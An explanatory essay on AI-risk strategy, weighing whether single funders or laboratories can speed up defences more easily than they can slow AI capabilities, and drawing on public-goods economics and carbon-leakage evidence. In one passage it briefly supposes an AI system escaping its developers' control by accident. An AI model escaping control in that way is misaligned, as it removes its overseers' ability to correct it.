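# Speeding Up Defences Alone, Slowing AI Together: The Argument from Unilateral Feasibility

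## The claim and the ideas behind it

People can try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by slowing the growth of dangerous capabilities or by building protective technology, which is any technology or research that lowers the harm AI can do. Protective technology includes software patching, the detection of new pathogens, and alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The unilateral feasibility asymmetry is the claim that one actor can speed up protective work alone, while slowing AI capabilities needs many actors to cooperate. For example, a foundation can pay for a pathogen detector without asking anyone, but it seems to need every serious developer on board to slow the frontier, the highest AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time.

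Many people draw practical advice from the asymmetry. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, so a defence is worth more if it exists before the danger does.
2. A single funder or laboratory can make a protective technology arrive sooner.
3. When a single funder or laboratory holds back from dangerous capabilities, other developers undo the effect, or their own work makes it small.
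4. Therefore a single funder or laboratory should put its effort into defences.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because being able to do something alone does not make it the best use of a funder's money. A defence can be easy to fund and do little good, while a delay of a few weeks might do a lot if it comes at the right moment. The premises also leave out the option of funding cooperation itself, for instance ways of checking whether developers keep their promises, or work on the case for a common rule (a limit on development that binds every relevant developer at once). A funder needs nobody's permission for that work either, although they cannot deliver the result alone. So the argument needs an extra premise that the asymmetry does not supply by itself, namely that defences do more good per unit of effort than restraint or coalition-building.

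### Two ideas about the order of technologies

Differential technological development means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and very hard to make any ban watertight in a world of many independent states. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned weapon can copy itself in the wild. He thought people could still influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear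 and diagnostics, and also delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, added that where a defence cannot come before the threat, shortening the gap between them still helps, because other countermeasures or luck may protect people until the defence arrives.

The technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) stated in *The Future of Humanity*, is that humanity will obtain, by one route or another, every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The reasoning is that even a neglected capability eventually becomes easier to reach, because general progress in instruments and understanding either opens an indirect route to it or makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture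 could be false. Some capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might continue doing research and never develop something they could have developed. He also noted that having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it.

The conjecture is a poor reason to give up on slowing AI, though people sometimes treat it as one. It concerns whether a capability ever arrives, so it is compatible with a delay of one year or twenty. Bostrom says explicitly that steering research funds can bring some capabilities sooner, so withholding funds can presumably delay them. The conjecture also covers defences. If it is true, most protective technologies will arrive eventually too, and a grant can only make one arrive sooner. Speeding up a defence by a year and slowing a danger by a year are then comparably valuable,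 since each changes the gap between the two dates by the same amount. The reason restraint is less promising for a single actor must therefore lie in how other actors behave, which is the subject of premise 3.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer at the Astera Institute, raised two further doubts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). First, he called Bostrom's passage on bans overly dismissive, since people are right to fit locks on their houses even though locks will not stop a determined burglar. He suggested that opposition to nuclear power may have stopped or considerably delayed certain types of nuclear technology without any direct ban, by raising the cost of developing them. Second, well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles thought that it would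 make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies especially worth promoting includes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), on the ground that it would help against other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it in that category. If an actor needs no permission to build what it considers a defence, nobody checks whether it has classified the technology correctly, and a laboratory can in good faith describe faster capability work as protective.

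### Who stated the asymmetry, and who assumed it

People have long wanted to favour defensive technology. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea to the Mohists, thinkers in China's Warring States period who both tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to defend themselves.

The modern discussion begins with K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular machines, some of which could copy themselves. In the chapter "Strategies and Survival", Drexler considered what people who fear such machines might do. Under local suppression, one country or a few would stop their own research, but Drexler objected that research would continue elsewhere and others would take the lead. Global suppression, by agreement or by force, would have to reach every state able to do the work. Under unilateral advance,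 one side would press on with development by itself. Drexler settled on a mixture of selective delay, national strength and international cooperation, all serving the building of "active shields", automated defences against hostile replicators. The claim about restraint is therefore already explicit in 1986, but the claim about defence is there only in part, since Drexler's lone actor is a state or an alliance and the defence is an enormous engineering programme, which nothing in the account implies a single foundation could carry out.

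In a 2002 paper, Bostrom took over the active shield and the worry about replicators, and mostly assumed the asymmetry. He wrote that people have the power to affect the rate of development, but added that the extent "depends on how we define 'we'", which leaves open how many must act. He came closer to stating the asymmetry elsewhere in the paper. He observed that some of the lesser risks are fairly cheap to counter, and pointed to organisations that map asteroids near the Earth and could use more funding. For arms races in nanotechnology, he thought a coordinated global strategy might be necessary. A single donor can expand asteroid mapping, while restraint in an arms race needs many states, but Bostrom drew no general rule from this contrast.

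By 2019 Bostrom was more definite about restraint. He sorted the ways in which a new technology could devastate civilisation and asked what one actor's extra caution would do in each case. If the danger is that powerful states gain from using a destructive technology, one cautious actor "may not help much". If almost anyone could cause the disaster, or if a great many people each profit from an action that is ruinous in total, one actor's caution does basically nothing. The exception is a technology with a hidden danger, where the disaster would be an accident. The pivotal actor's caution could help there, provided that many less careful developers are not close behind. An AI system that escapes its developers' control by accident fits this exception better than the other cases, so even on Bostrom's account the value of restraint depends on how close the followers are. He still recommended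 some individual restraint, telling researchers, funders and entrepreneurs in the same pages to stay away from laser isotope separation, a method that could make uranium enrichment easier. He also told them to boost disease monitoring.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, philanthropic funders and companies. Their model is clean energy, where cheaper low-emission technology has helped to curb a harm caused by older technology. They distinguish safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less harmful, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage without changing the risky technology, and from substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. Carbon capture at a power station is a safety technology, and a solar panel is a substitute for the station. They propose delaying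 or halting technologies that increase risk as well as advancing those that reduce it, and their abstract does not rank the two proposals by how many actors each requires. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach and keeps both proposals. If Sandbrink and colleagues rely on an asymmetry between the two, they do so tacitly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the defensive half of the argument its slogan, "d/acc", in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wanted developers to choose technologies that make a society easier to defend, such as protection against pandemics, secure software and tools for judging information, because profit alone would not lead the market to them. He had doubts about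 controlling AI through one central body, largely because of the power that body would hold. That objection differs from the claim that restraint fails unless everyone joins, and someone could accept either without the other. Buterin assumed that scattered builders can make progress on defence by themselves, but he did not make the comparison with restraint an explicit premise.

Sandberg states the argument most clearly. He starts from the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning actors each decide separately whether to take a step that affects everyone, and only one has to misjudge for it to be taken. If ten actors each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent, and it approaches certainty as more actors join. Sandberg concludes that "we need unanimity" to discourage a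 risky technology. The same arithmetic favours beneficial projects. A good safety project can still go ahead if most funders wrongly turn it down, because "it is enough that some, or even one, do it".

Sandberg's reasoning is sound for the cases it describes, but people now use it to support broader advice. Preventing a technology altogether requires every developer to agree, but someone who wants only to delay it may get part of the benefit by persuading some of them. A single funder can ensure that a defence is developed, but not that it is used. Sandberg's own chapter gives the example of permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. The American military resented them, installed them years late even after they became mandatory, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

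His survey of past bans also gives a more mixed picture than the slogan of unanimity suggests. No ban he examined was completely effective. Bans tended to work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tended to fail where the technology is cheap and easy to hide, where incentives are strong, or where many parties have a stake. Frontier AI has features of both groups, since training the largest models takes conspicuous data centres but demand for the results is immense.

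### Why one actor's restraint may achieve little

Premise 3 conflates several mechanisms that have different remedies. One is displacement, the movement of talent, capital, customers or research from an actor that holds back to actors that do not. Sandberg's survey includes a mild case. In 1996 the United States Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders kept supporting the research, individual states later funded it themselves to keep it from moving abroad, and the field continued in America and elsewhere.

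The leakage rate measures how much of one actor's restraint others cancel. It is the increase in others' activity that the restraint causes, divided by the actor's own reduction:

leakage rate = (increase in others' activity caused by the restraint) ÷ (the actor's own reduction)

Suppose that all developers together do 1,000 units of capability research a year, and that one laboratory cuts its own research from 200 units to 100. Some of its staff and customers go to rivals, who do 30 more units as a result. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3, and the world total falls by 70 units, to 930. At a rate of 1 the cut leaves the total unchanged, and above 1 the total rises. The rate can also be negative. If the rivals took the laboratory's decision as a reason for caution and cut 20 units themselves, the rate would be −0.2 and the total would fall by 120.

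The numerator includes only the growth among rivals that the pause caused, meaning growth that would not have happened without it. Nobody observes this growth directly. Rivals in a fast-growing industry expand anyway, so an observer who saw them grow after one laboratory paused could easily count all of their growth as leakage.

Coverage shortfall is the part of a problem that remains because some actors never joined the restraint, even if they did not speed up in response. In the example, it is the 800 units of research that the other laboratories were already doing. Even with no leakage, the laboratory's cut of 100 units would leave 900 in place, so most of the apparent futility here does not come from rivals taking advantage. A policy that kept staff and customers from moving would reduce leakage but not the shortfall, which shrinks only if more actors join.

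Both measures add up activity, but the sum is the wrong quantity for some dangers. If the harm comes from the most capable system in existence, its timing depends on the fastest developer. Suppose laboratories A, B and C would reach a dangerous capability in months 12, 15 and 20. If A stops, the capability arrives three months later, even if A was doing nine-tenths of all the research and leakage is zero. If only B stops, there is no delay. If both stop, the delay is eight months, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects. Displacement could shorten these delays, for instance if A's researchers joined B and brought its date forward to month 14. The delays could also be longer, because B may depend on ideas it would have learned from A. For harms that grow with the total amount of AI in use, such as fraud, the sum is the better guide, and a modest cut by one large company reduces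 the harm somewhat even if it does not delay the most capable systems.

For a long time these distinctions mattered mainly to philanthropists choosing between grants. They became a practical concern for AI laboratories in 2026, when the heads of several leading ones publicly endorsed pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. A chief executive who holds that view has to decide whether to slow down before rivals do, and what to expect from them in the meantime.

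## How many actors must take part: inventing a defence and delaying a capability

A chief executive in that position would first want to know how much later a dangerous capability would arrive if only their laboratory slowed down. The simplest way to work this out is to give every developer a fixed date. If developer i would reach the capability at date tᵢ, the capability first exists at

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

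which is just the earliest of the dates. One developer can lower T without anybody's help, by arriving before the others. To raise T to a later date T′, every developer who would have arrived before T′ has to wait, and developer i has to wait at least T′ − tᵢ.

Take three laboratories, A, B and C, that would reach the capability in months 24, 30 and 36.

| Who waits 12 months | First arrival | Delay gained |
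|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | 0 |
| A | Month 30 | 6 months |
| B | Month 24 | 0 |
| C | Month 24 | 0 |
| A and B | Month 36 | 12 months |
| A, B and C | Month 36 | 12 months |

A's 12-month wait delays the capability by only six months, because B reaches it in month 30 whatever A does. If A and B both wait until month 36, C adds nothing by joining them, since it would not have reached the capability sooner anyway. The number of developers who must take part therefore depends on the length of the delay. A six-month delay requires one laboratory, a 12-month delay requires two, and anything longer requires all three. The leader also has to wait the longest. To hold the capability back until month 40, A must wait 16 months, B ten and C four.

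Now suppose that a university group publishes a defence in month 18. That one project is enough for the defence to exist from then on, even if every other group would have needed until month 40 or had decided not to try. The funder may still have contributed less than it seems. If a second group was going to publish the same defence in month 20, the grant brought it forward by only two months. A grant doesn't bring the defence forward at all unless the funded project finishes before all the others. If three groups would finish a defence in months 24, 30 and 36, speeding up the slowest by 12 months only produces a second copy in month 24.

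### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

This pattern is familiar in the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that the level of such a good is not always the sum of the contributions. The sum does set the level of an additive good, such as cleaner air. The largest single contribution sets the level of a best-shot good, such as a published discovery, so X = max xᵢ. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, such as a ban that any one party can break, and Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote this rule as X = min xᵢ. Inventing a defence is a best-shot good because the fastest project determines when the defence arrives for everybody. Delaying a capability is a weakest-link good because the least patient developer determines when the capability arrives.

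Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied similar distinctions to problems between states. Deflecting an asteroid, eradicating polio and limiting climate change would each benefit every country, but countries have very different incentives to do them. Barrett called deflecting an asteroid a single best effort, which one state or a few can supply. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, since the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. A separate chapter covers mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states ought not to do.

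Free riding should be worst for best-shot goods, because one contribution is enough and everyone can hope that someone else will make it. It should be mildest for weakest-link goods, because every contribution is essential and anyone who shirks loses the good themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. A defence may therefore go unfunded even if a single foundation could pay for it.

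Whether the mild free riding in weakest-link goods helps restraint depends on what a defector stands to gain. Suppose two laboratories each value a year's delay at 10 units and lose 4 by waiting, and the delay happens only if both wait. If both do, each gains 6. A laboratory that defects gets 0, so neither wants to. Now add a prize of 8 for a laboratory that reaches the capability while the other is waiting. Defecting now yields 8 instead of 6, and the arrangement collapses, although both laboratories would do better if both waited than if neither did. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies could restrain themselves without enforcement is about which case is closer to the truth, that is, whether the companies fear the capability more than they want to be first.

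### One actor can also bring a danger forward

The formula for T is the same whether or not anyone wants the technology. If A, B and C all agree to wait until month 40 but a fourth laboratory reaches the capability in month 20, the capability arrives four months earlier than it would have with no agreement and no fourth laboratory.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the unilateralist's curse a formal model. In it, N agents each estimate the value of some initiative, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. An agent goes ahead if their estimate is positive. When the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

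P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value lies one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16 per cent. With four agents, P is about half. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of several estimates tends to be too high, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat had acted alone, for protective reasons,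 and helped to hasten the atomic bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong. A funder who is confident that a project is defensive is in much the same position as Rotblat was.

The same arithmetic applies to an agreement that needs everyone. If four developers must all join a worthwhile pause, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthless, the pause fails about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this blocking as the same problem in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Honest mistakes therefore lead to too many launches of dangerous technology and too few joint pauses.

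They recommend that agents in this position become more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent with one peer should act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and an agent with three peers only if it exceeds 1. For a funder, this means asking why others who could have paid for a project turned it down.

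Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument, which is that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that a bad idea. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. They suspect that this discouragement has weakened in science, which now rewards people for being first. That seems right for AI development, where being first also attracts customers and investment.

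Everyone able to act does sometimes hold back voluntarily. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975. But it only had to last for months, and a delay that short probably harms scientists much less than it would harm a company with investors.

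### When a defence starts to protect people

A defence protects nobody until someone uses it. Suppose a pathogen detector is invented in month 18, three hospital networks install it 3, 8 and 20 months later, and the danger arrives in month 24. The networks are ready in months 21, 26 and 38. If a detector protects only the patients of the network that owns it, protection is additive, and one of the three networks is ready in time. If an outbreak that starts anywhere soon reaches everyone, protection is closer to a weakest-link good, and it is complete only in month 38, 14 months after the danger arrives.

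A weakest-link defence gives complete protection only once the last network has adopted it. Bringing that date forward to month 24 requires every network that would have adopted later to hurry, and one slow network can hold up the whole system. Delaying the first arrival of a capability has the same structure, because every developer who would have reached it earlier must wait, and one fast laboratory can defeat the pause. For weakest-link defences, the asymmetry therefore covers only invention, not adoption. The incentives for adoption may still be better than those for restraint, because a hospital that installs a detector usually benefits from it.

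Inventing the detector a month earlier still gets it installed a month earlier if installation takes the same amount of time. But if the networks install it only after they have seen an attack, it makes no difference whether the inventor finishes in month 18 or 23.

The combination is especially bad when the attackers need only one success. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, modelled a contest that sets the defenders' weakest effort against the attackers' best. Computer security can resemble this, since one unpatched machine may let an intruder into a whole network. Alignment research has a similar gap between publication and use. Anyone can publish a method, but de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, argue that collective action will be necessary to ensure that developers build AI with adequate safety measures.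 Some defences avoid the problem because nobody else has to install them. A country that deflects an asteroid, for example, protects everyone.

### Does research escape the cooperation problem?

Climate economists have already examined a similar asymmetry. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Scott Barrett tested the common hope that research into clean technology would succeed where treaties to cut emissions had failed. He found that a treaty generally would not achieve more by relying on the development and adoption of breakthrough technologies, unless those technologies become more attractive as more countries adopt them.

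Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, shows that a treaty on emission cuts achieves little in a simple model where countries can leave whenever it suits them. Only three countries join. With 100 countries, and costs and benefits scaled so that each country acting alone cuts one unit, the treaty raises total cuts from 100 units to 106, while full cooperation would reach 10,000. Barrett warns against taking the number three literally. More countries can join a weaker treaty, but each then cuts less, and the total still falls far short of full cooperation.

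Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?*, explain how the 2006 model treats research. The breakthrough takes a fixed amount of research, M, and each country that later adopts the technology pays a fixed cost, c. Research is the manageable part because, if the expected benefits are large enough, countries can contribute exactly M between them without a treaty. A country that gave less would lose the breakthrough, and one that gave more would gain nothing extra.

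The difficulty is getting countries to adopt the technology once it exists. Suppose there are ten countries, each adoption gives every country a benefit of 1, and adopting costs a country 3.5. No country adopts alone, because it would lose 2.5. If four adopt together, each receives 4 and so gains 0.5 after the cost. A fifth country would gain 1.5 by joining but 4 by staying out, so the coalition stops at four. If all ten adopted, each would gain 6.5, which is more than any country gains when only four adopt.

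The exception needs costs that fall as adoption spreads. Narita and Wagner (2011), in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, reproduce Barrett's equations for this case. If m other countries out of N have switched, one more country switches when

B − C(N − m)/N ≥ G

where B is its own benefit from switching, C is the cost of being the first to switch, and G is what it would gain from cutting emissions by ordinary means. With N = 10, B = 4.5, C = 10 and G = 1, the first country to switch would pay 10 to gain 4.5. After six others have switched, the next country nets only 0.5, which is still less than 1. After seven it nets 1.5, so the remaining countries follow out of self-interest. Nobody switching and everybody switching are both stable outcomes. If ordinary abatement gives every country 2 units and costs the country doing it 1, each country gets 19 when nobody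 switches and 44 when everybody does. A treaty then only has to get countries past the tipping point, and after that nobody has a reason to leave.

That is much easier than policing a ban, but it can still fail. Narita and Wagner point out that adoption takes time. Early adopters may lose by switching unless others follow, so they have to guess whether others will. In some cases the outcome depends entirely on those expectations, and a good technology goes unused because each country expects the others not to adopt it.

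Hoel and de Zeeuw found a second solution by letting further research reduce the cost of adoption. In the ten-country example, suppose 30 units of research would bring the cost down from 3.5 to 1, the point at which adoption pays for itself. If the ten countries share the research equally, each spends 3 on research and 1 on adoption and receives 10, for a net gain of 6. No country gains by cutting its share, since the cost would then stay too high and nobody would adopt. This works for up to 90 units of research, or N(N − 1) in general. Beyond that, the result is again a small coalition that achieves very little. The outcome in which nobody pays for research is also stable, so the countries could get stuck there. A single rich funder could remove that risk by paying for all 30 units, after which no country would need a treaty to adopt.

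For someone choosing between AI defences, this suggests funding work to make them cheaper and easier to use, as well as the invention itself. A security tool that costs each company more than it saves that company will spread only through rules or subsidies, however well it works. Barrett drew a similar lesson for climate policy. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Barrett Proposal* describes a plan that combines agreements on research and technology standards. *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution* (Barrett, 2009) argues that spending on climate research is low mainly because the research pays off only if governments also cooperate to raise the price of carbon.

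A few climate technologies do need only one country. Barrett cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,500 ships spraying seawater to whiten clouds could offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide for around $4 billion. A single government could do that without a treaty and despite other countries' objections, which worries Barrett. One study he cites found that 3°C of warming would cut India's agricultural capacity by nearly a third and raise that of China, Russia and the United States by perhaps 6 to 8 per cent. If India cooled the planet to save its harvests, the others might object, intervene militarily or try to warm it again.

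### Fixed dates and independent developers

The calculation with months 24, 30 and 36 assumes that everyone knows the dates. Nobody does, and this uncertainty makes a follower's restraint more valuable. Suppose A is equally likely to arrive in month 24 or month 36, while B and C keep their dates of 30 and 36. The first arrival is then in month 24 or month 30, with an average of 27. If B waits 12 months, the first arrival is in month 24 or month 36, with an average of 30. If A waits 12 months instead, the first arrival is always in month 30. B's restraint therefore delays the first arrival by three months on average, the same as A's, because B might have turned out to be first. In a race among ten equal laboratories where a breakthrough is equally likely in any month, the average time to the first breakthrough rises from 24 months to about 26.7 if one laboratory drops out. Good evidence that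 one laboratory is far and reliably ahead would restore the original result, in which only the leader's restraint makes a difference.

The calculation also assumes that each developer keeps to its own date whatever the others do. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. An idealised game cannot show how many months a real company would gain or lose, but this result is evidence against treating rivals as independent.

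Whether rivals speed up or slow down in response to A's wait matters more than whether they respond at all. If displacement brought B forward to month 26, A's 12-month wait would gain only two months. If B were copying A and always arrived six months later, A's wait would push B back to month 42. The capability would then not arrive until C reached it in month 36, and A's wait would gain the full 12 months. Records of rivals hiring faster or raising more money because a leader had paused would be evidence for the first case, and signs that followers depend on the leader's papers, staff or model outputs would support the second. If B chose to wait because A had, one laboratory's decision could achieve the delay that the table shows only when two laboratories wait.

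Finally, some defences might need the dangerous capability itself, for instance if only a very capable AI system can find the software flaws that another such system would exploit. If the defence takes six months of work after the capability appears, delaying the capability by a year delays the defence by a year too, and there are still six months without protection. A funder could shorten that period by preparing in advance, and the developer could shorten it by giving defenders access before anyone else.

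## Carbon leakage: how it arises and how large it is

Carbon leakage happens when a country makes its industry pay for emitting carbon dioxide and this causes emissions to rise elsewhere. Suppose a carbon price cuts a country's emissions by 100 million tonnes a year but raises emissions in the rest of the world by 15 million tonnes. The leakage rate is 15 ÷ 100, or 15 per cent, and world emissions fall by 85 million tonnes.

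### How a carbon price moves emissions

Governments price carbon through a tax or through an emissions trading system, in which they cap total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Either way, carbon-intensive goods become more expensive to make. A steel mill that emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel pays €100 more per tonne of steel when the carbon price is €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A foreign mill that pays nothing for its emissions can undercut it, so some customers switch and the foreign mill produces more. Investment shifts abroad more slowly. When the company next builds a mill, it may choose a country without a carbon price, and that mill will run for decades.

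When some countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more, even if no factory loses a customer. Suppose a group of countries stops burning coal that would have emitted 80 million tonnes. For every dollar the price falls, users elsewhere burn enough extra coal to emit 2 million tonnes, and mines produce less coal, by an amount that would have emitted 6 million tonnes. The price therefore falls by $10. Other users then emit 20 million tonnes more, so leakage through this channel is 25 per cent. If mines produced the same amount at any price, the price would fall until other users burned all the coal the group had given up, and leakage would be 100 per cent.

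A carbon price can also reduce emissions elsewhere. It encourages companies to develop cleaner technology, which other countries may then adopt because it has become cheap. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes another effect. A taxed industry replaces carbon with clean inputs such as capital, and if the total stock of capital is fixed, it draws some of that capital away from untaxed industries, which then shrink and emit less. In their model, this can offset some or all of the ordinary leakage. But the same economists' follow-up, *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, found that, leaving aside the climate benefit, the tax reduced welfare in every case where leakage was negative.

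The leakage rate is the net result of all these effects. In the 100-million-tonne example, foreign factories might add 6 million tonnes by taking over sales, new plants abroad 3 million and cheaper fuel 10 million, while the spread of cleaner technology might save 4 million, for a net increase of 15 million tonnes abroad.

### What models forecast

Most forecasts of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which are simulated economies where prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The modeller runs the simulation with and without the carbon price and compares emissions abroad. Branger and Quirion, in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies. The estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent.

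Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed newer work and found a much wider spread. Across 25 modelling studies, forecasts ran from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. The mean is probably higher because of the models they included. Many covered only the power sector or a single heavy industry, and economy-wide models gave rates about 17 percentage points lower, other things being equal. Some covered policies in only part of a country. In one model, leakage from California's trading system was 45 per cent, because Californian utilities can buy electricity from neighbouring states.

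The forecast leakage rate fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of world emissions that a policy covered. It also matters which countries join. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's (EU) effort. Each new participant therefore helps both by cutting its own emissions and by no longer absorbing production from the others.

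### What researchers measured

The EU launched its emissions trading system in 2005, and it eventually covered more than 12,000 power and manufacturing plants. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2017) calculated how much carbon went into the goods countries traded and tested whether these flows shifted in industries where the system imposed higher costs. They used four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence of leakage. The industries differed enough that a strong effect would have shown up. In an earlier, preliminary analysis, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, they put the cost of the carbon in a product at 0.1 to 50 per cent of its price.

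In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) matched regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones and compared how their emissions changed after 2000. The two groups' emissions moved together until the system began. The regulated firms then cut their emissions by 14 per cent relative to the others in 2005–2007 and by 16 per cent in 2008–2012.

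They then checked whether the emissions had moved elsewhere. A firm that loses customers to foreign rivals, or starts buying parts it used to make, should add less value, but neither value added nor employment detectably fell. Imports rose by an estimated 4.5 per cent in the second period, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the top of the plausible range, a rise of 18.6 per cent, would explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. The firms had instead invested in cleaner production.

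This is good evidence that French industry did not simply move its emissions abroad, but Colmer and colleagues could not directly study firms that closed. The estimated emissions cuts also lost statistical significance when they used a stricter matching method, which removed almost half the sample.

The evidence on investment is less reassuring. Chen and colleagues pooled the studies they considered most reliable and found that carbon pricing had no significant effect on international trade but clearly shifted investment towards places without a carbon price. Chinese companies in regional pilot schemes opened subsidiaries elsewhere within a few years, although carbon cost them only about $5 a tonne. The effect was weaker in Germany. The researcher Nicolas Koch told Clean Energy Wire that carbon pricing had not led the vast majority of internationally active German companies to invest more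 outside the EU, and that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, where moving is expensive.

Companies can also shift production between sites they already own. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues tracked multinationals' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* and, according to Chen and colleagues, found no significant sign of such shifts. In China, however, regulated firms did shift emissions to unregulated sister companies. In Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama, companies under an emissions trading system also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, which is negative leakage.

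### Why forecasts and measurements differ

The forecasts and the measurements cover different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Models add up leakage through every channel they include. Studies that compare regulated with unregulated firms cannot detect leakage through fuel prices, because a lower world coal price affects both groups. A study can therefore find no leakage through trade even if the total rate is 10 or 20 per cent.

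The early European policy was also mild. Permit prices rose above €30, halved in April 2006 when the cap turned out to be too loose, and fell almost to zero by the end of 2007. For most of 2008–2012 they were between €8 and €15. Manufacturers received most of their permits free, and energy was a small part of most firms' costs, so few had much reason to leave Europe. By contrast, a modeller can simulate a price several times higher and let companies adjust to it fully.

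The trade studies mostly cover the system's first decade or so, and a company that has just built a steelworks will not abandon it over a few years of modest carbon costs. The evidence from that period fits a leakage rate well below 100 per cent, so most of the cut in emissions was probably not offset by increases elsewhere. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if one region imposed a very high carbon price for 20 years.

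### Charging for carbon at the border

A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the carbon emitted in making a good. ICAP, a partnership of governments with an interest in emissions trading, describes it as applying tariffs or other measures to goods from countries without comparable carbon pricing. Foreign producers lose the advantage of paying nothing for carbon when they sell into the regulated market.

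The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers declare the emissions from producing their goods and buy certificates at a price tied to that of EU permits, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. Producing 1,000 tonnes of steel might emit 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If an EU permit costs €80 per tonne emitted and the producer has paid €20 per tonne at home, the importer owes 2,000 × €60, or €120,000. The EU reduces the bill while its own producers still receive free permits, which it plans to phase out in these industries by 2034.

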